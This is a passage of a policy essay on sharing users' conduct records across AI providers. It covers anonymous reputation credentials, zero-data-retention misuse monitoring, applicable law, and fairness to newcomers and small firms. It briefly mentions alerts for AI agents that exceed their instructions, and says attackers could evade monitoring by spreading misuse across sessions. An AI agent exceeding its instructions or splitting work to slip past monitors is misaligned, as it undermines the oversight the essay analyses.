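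Governments could also contribute. Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* for an AI threat fusion centre, where officials and AI companies would pool what they know. She points out that much of the government's information about how hostile groups seek dangerous capabilities is highly classified. A company might therefore receive a warning without the evidence behind it, and a customer refused because of that warning would have no evidence to dispute.

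Warnings suit serious cases, since a recipient that investigates for itself can catch the sender's mistake. But they don't pass on good records, so a researcher with five years of good conduct at one provider would still start with no reputation at the next.

### Proving a good score without giving a name

Cryptography offers a way to carry a record without a central file of names. Au, Kapadia and Susilo (2012) designed a system called BLACR, short for blacklistable anonymous credentials with reputation. Applied to AI access, it would work as follows:

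1. An issuer checks the tester's identity once and signs a credential tied to a secret number, $x$, that only she knows.
2. Each time she logs in, her software uses $x$ and a fresh number to make a ticket. Nobody without $x$ can tell that two tickets come from the same person.
3. After the session, the provider can give the ticket a score, such as +1 for a confirmed authorised test or −10 for a violation, and put it on a list.
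4. At her next login, her software finds her own tickets on the list, adds up the scores and proves that the total is high enough.

The last step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Ticket $i$ contains a number $b_i$ and a second number $t_i$. The ticket is hers if $t_i = b_i^{\,x}$, calculated in a mathematical group where working backwards to $x$ is impractical. If $s_i$ is the ticket's score and $T$ the provider's threshold, she proves that

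$$\sum_{i \,:\, t_i = b_i^{\,x}} s_i \;\ge\; T$$

without revealing $x$ or which tickets are hers. The proof covers every ticket on the list, so she can't leave out a bad one.

BLACR allows separate scores for different categories, so a provider could require a good record in security work and no violations in biology. It can also penalize repeated violations more heavily. No authority holds a master key that would reveal a user's identity.

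The main technical drawback is that a user's computer has to do more work at each login as the list of tickets grows. At a millisecond per entry, a list of a million tickets would take about 17 minutes. Au and colleagues reduce this with an "express lane", which lets a regular user reuse proof of her earlier score and process only the new entries.

Anonymity creates a bigger problem for AI providers. If they can't link a user's sessions, they can't spot misuse that looks harmless in any single session, like the dating-app fraud. They also couldn't help the police find someone who used the model in an attack. A small tier may offer little anonymity anyway, because if only one member asks about railway signals, for example, that member is easy to recognise.

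Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) propose personhood credentials as a compromise. An issuer gives each person only one credential, and the holder has a separate pseudonym at each service, as with Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A provider can therefore follow her conduct from session to session but can't connect her to her pseudonym at another provider.

That stops a user from resetting their identity at one provider but, by design, carries no record to the next. A combined scheme could use a stable pseudonym within each provider and a BLACR-style proof when the user applies to a new one. Legal requirements aside, a provider might accept this scheme for help with confirming flaws but still want a real name before supplying attack code.

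Both systems depend on the issuer to give each person only one credential. If a careless or corrupt issuer gives someone two, she can ruin the first and start again with the second. Adler and colleagues expect several issuers to exist, which limits the power of each but means that one person might hold a credential from all of them. The scheme would be only as strict as the laxest issuer that providers accept. The mathematics also doesn't prevent a trusted user from giving her secret to somebody else.

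### Records and zero data retention

All three designs need someone to observe conduct long enough to judge it, which zero data retention prevents. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* attributes the company's 30-day retention rule to misuse spread across sessions and accounts. Many banks, law firms and other regulated customers couldn't accept the rule, partly because they would have had to notify their own clients and change their contracts.

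Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic opened as a public beta in November 2026, moves the stored data to the customer. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, explains that customers must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but in their own cloud storage and under their own encryption keys. The cloud company runs Anthropic's software, which scans this data from time to time. If the software finds something suspicious, the customer receives a "Safety Case". According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, this lists the type of harm and identifies the conversations involved. The customer's security team reads those conversations and reports back, while Anthropic gets an alert but not the text.

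OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is similar. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two versions, one that keeps the content on the customer's systems and one that keeps it on OpenAI's systems, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert, and may use them to decide whether to take action. A customer who appeals can choose to show OpenAI the relevant content.

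These systems make it possible to keep a conduct record for customers who would otherwise leave almost none. A provider could keep a year of alerts without keeping any of the text users typed. The alerts also cover AI agents that exceed their instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), so a record would need to note which kind of problem each alert described.

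But Anthropic's version leaves the customer to judge its own staff. A firm that could lose its tier has a reason to dismiss a real alert as a false alarm, just as Gujarat's factories had a reason to hire lenient auditors. An alert shared without the conversation is also poor evidence for another provider, which cannot read what was said or tell whether the first provider's system is prone to false alarms. Anthropic has not disclosed how long a stretch of traffic its software examines at once. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that this matters for judging what an attacker could hide by spreading out the work.

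The promise of privacy also has exceptions. In *API and data retention*, Anthropic reserves the right to keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even under zero data retention. It is unclear how this applies when the only stored copy belongs to the customer. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe harm, it can notify a particular customer in writing that certain models no longer qualify for zero retention, and its staff may then read flagged content.

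For a shared record, it would be better for the customer to keep the flagged conversation for as long as the entry lasts. The customer could give the provider a cryptographic fingerprint of the text, which would expose any later change. If the customer and provider disagreed, an independent reviewer bound by confidentiality could read the original. The scheme would need a penalty for customers who falsely claimed to have lost the conversation.

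Keeping a shared record may get harder. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing private inference, which would hide prompts from the company even while the model processes them. Any monitoring would then have to run inside the same sealed system as the model.

### What the law allows

Some laws plainly cover a shared record, while others depend on its design.

| Law | What is clear | What is arguable |
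|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's ban on social scoring | It has applied since February 2025, to companies as well as governments, and protects people rather than firms | Whether a particular exclusion is disproportionate; whether a simple count of violations involves an AI system at all |
| EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | It covers a bureau's named files on people in the EU | Whether losing a tier is serious enough to trigger the rules on automated decisions; whether anonymous tickets are personal data |
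| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | It covers reports that employers buy to vet staff, but not a provider's report of its own dealings with a customer | Whether it covers a bureau's report that an AI provider uses to decide on professional access |
| Competition law | It covers agreements between competing providers | Whether sharing records without agreeing to exclude anyone restricts competition |

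The AI Act forbids scoring people's behaviour only when the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the conduct. A record of attempted hacking that affects access to hacking tools is probably lawful. Such a score would risk breaching the Act if a landlord used it, if it drew on unpaid bills, or if it led to a lifetime ban for sharing an account.

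The GDPR gives people the right not to face a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions exist, for example where a contract requires such a decision, but the person can then normally ask for human review. Schufa, a German credit bureau, argued that it only calculated scores and left the decisions to banks. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to an AI conduct bureau if providers relied heavily on its scores.

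Adding a person at the end may not be enough, because an employee who sees only an alert's category and severity may be approving the decision without reviewing it. In 2025 the same court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision about them. A company whose support staff cannot explain its checks would struggle to provide one. Entries that accuse someone of a crime may also need specific legal authority, because the GDPR restricts private records of criminal offences.

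American credit-reporting law covers reports on a person's character or reputation that are used to help decide whether they qualify for credit, a job or certain other transactions. A bureau that collects several providers' findings looks much like the agencies the law regulates. The main argument against applying the law is that a tester seeking a professional tool is acting as a business rather than a consumer. A cautious bureau would follow the law anyway, because a fair scheme needs its duties to notify people, investigate disputes and remove most negative entries after seven years.

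Competition law treats sharing facts differently from agreeing on what to do about them. In 1925 the US Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information about contractors who were abusing their supply contracts, with each maker free to decide whether to sell. A joint promise to refuse everyone on a list would be riskier. In 1985 the court said that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member isn't automatically illegal unless the cooperative has market power or controls something its competitors need.

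The EU's court approved a shared register of Spanish borrowers in principle in 2006. Its conditions included a market that was not highly concentrated, records that did not reveal which bank had supplied them, and equal access for all lenders. Only a few companies make the most capable AI models, so the first condition is hard to meet. Exchanging warnings about distillation is especially delicate because the people shut out may be building a rival product. An independent bureau with published criteria would be easier to defend than a private list kept by the largest providers.

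### Correcting errors across providers

When an entry is wrong, every copy of it has to be corrected. If Anthropic had sent the 42,000 bans it overturned in the first half of 2026 to five competitors, it would have had 210,000 entries to withdraw. Providers should therefore look up the current entry each time they make a decision, instead of storing their own copies. The bureau should also log which providers have looked up each entry, so that it can tell them when the entry changes and they can reconsider any refusal based on it.

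While an appeal is open, the entry could carry a "disputed" label that bars other providers from refusing the user solely because of that entry. The provider that made the accusation could still suspend the user. This would limit the damage from an error to one company, though a guilty user could appeal to keep access elsewhere for a few more weeks. A short deadline for deciding appeals would reduce that extra time.

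Some users can't safely appeal a flag if they have to share the flagged content with the provider. A law firm may have no right to show OpenAI a privileged document, even to prove that a flag was wrong, and a tester may have promised her client secrecy. These users could appeal instead to an outside reviewer whom the client also accepts.

### Newcomers, small firms and people without papers

A bureau should treat people with no history differently from people with a bad one. Someone with no history could start with a low cap on sensitive work and build a record. A shared record would also help people who are new to one provider but not to the field. In the tester's example, a new provider that counted her clean year elsewhere would spare her a second twelve-month probation, a benefit worth about $21,100 to her.

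Small firms face a statistical disadvantage. A firm with 3 flags in 100 sensitive requests and one with 300 in 10,000 both have a rate of 3%. But the small firm's underlying rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 8.5%, while the large firm's is between about 2.7% and 3.4%. A provider that refuses any firm whose rate could plausibly exceed 5% would reject only the small firm, though the evidence against it is no worse. The provider could instead ask the small firm for more evidence, such as confirmation from clients.

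The privacy systems add to the burden. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer pays for storage and needs staff to investigate alerts, which is easier for a bank than for a firm with two testers. Delays also hurt small firms more, because a small firm may lose its only contract while it waits. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks but warns that high demand is making reviews take longer. If the providers accepted each other's identity checks, a firm would have to go through that part of the process only once.

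Applicants from countries with poor documentation may be unable to start a record. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Few of them are likely to be penetration testers, but many more people live where business registers are offline or nobody issues the required certificates. Wybitul suggests that providers work with regional authorities and approve such applicants manually in the meantime.

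A known university or incident-response team could also vouch for an applicant, risking some of its own standing if she misused her access. This would most help people with good connections, so a provider would still need a capped starting tier for those without them. If governments issue credentials, one could refuse a researcher who had exposed its spyware, so providers should let applicants choose from several issuers, including some outside their own country.
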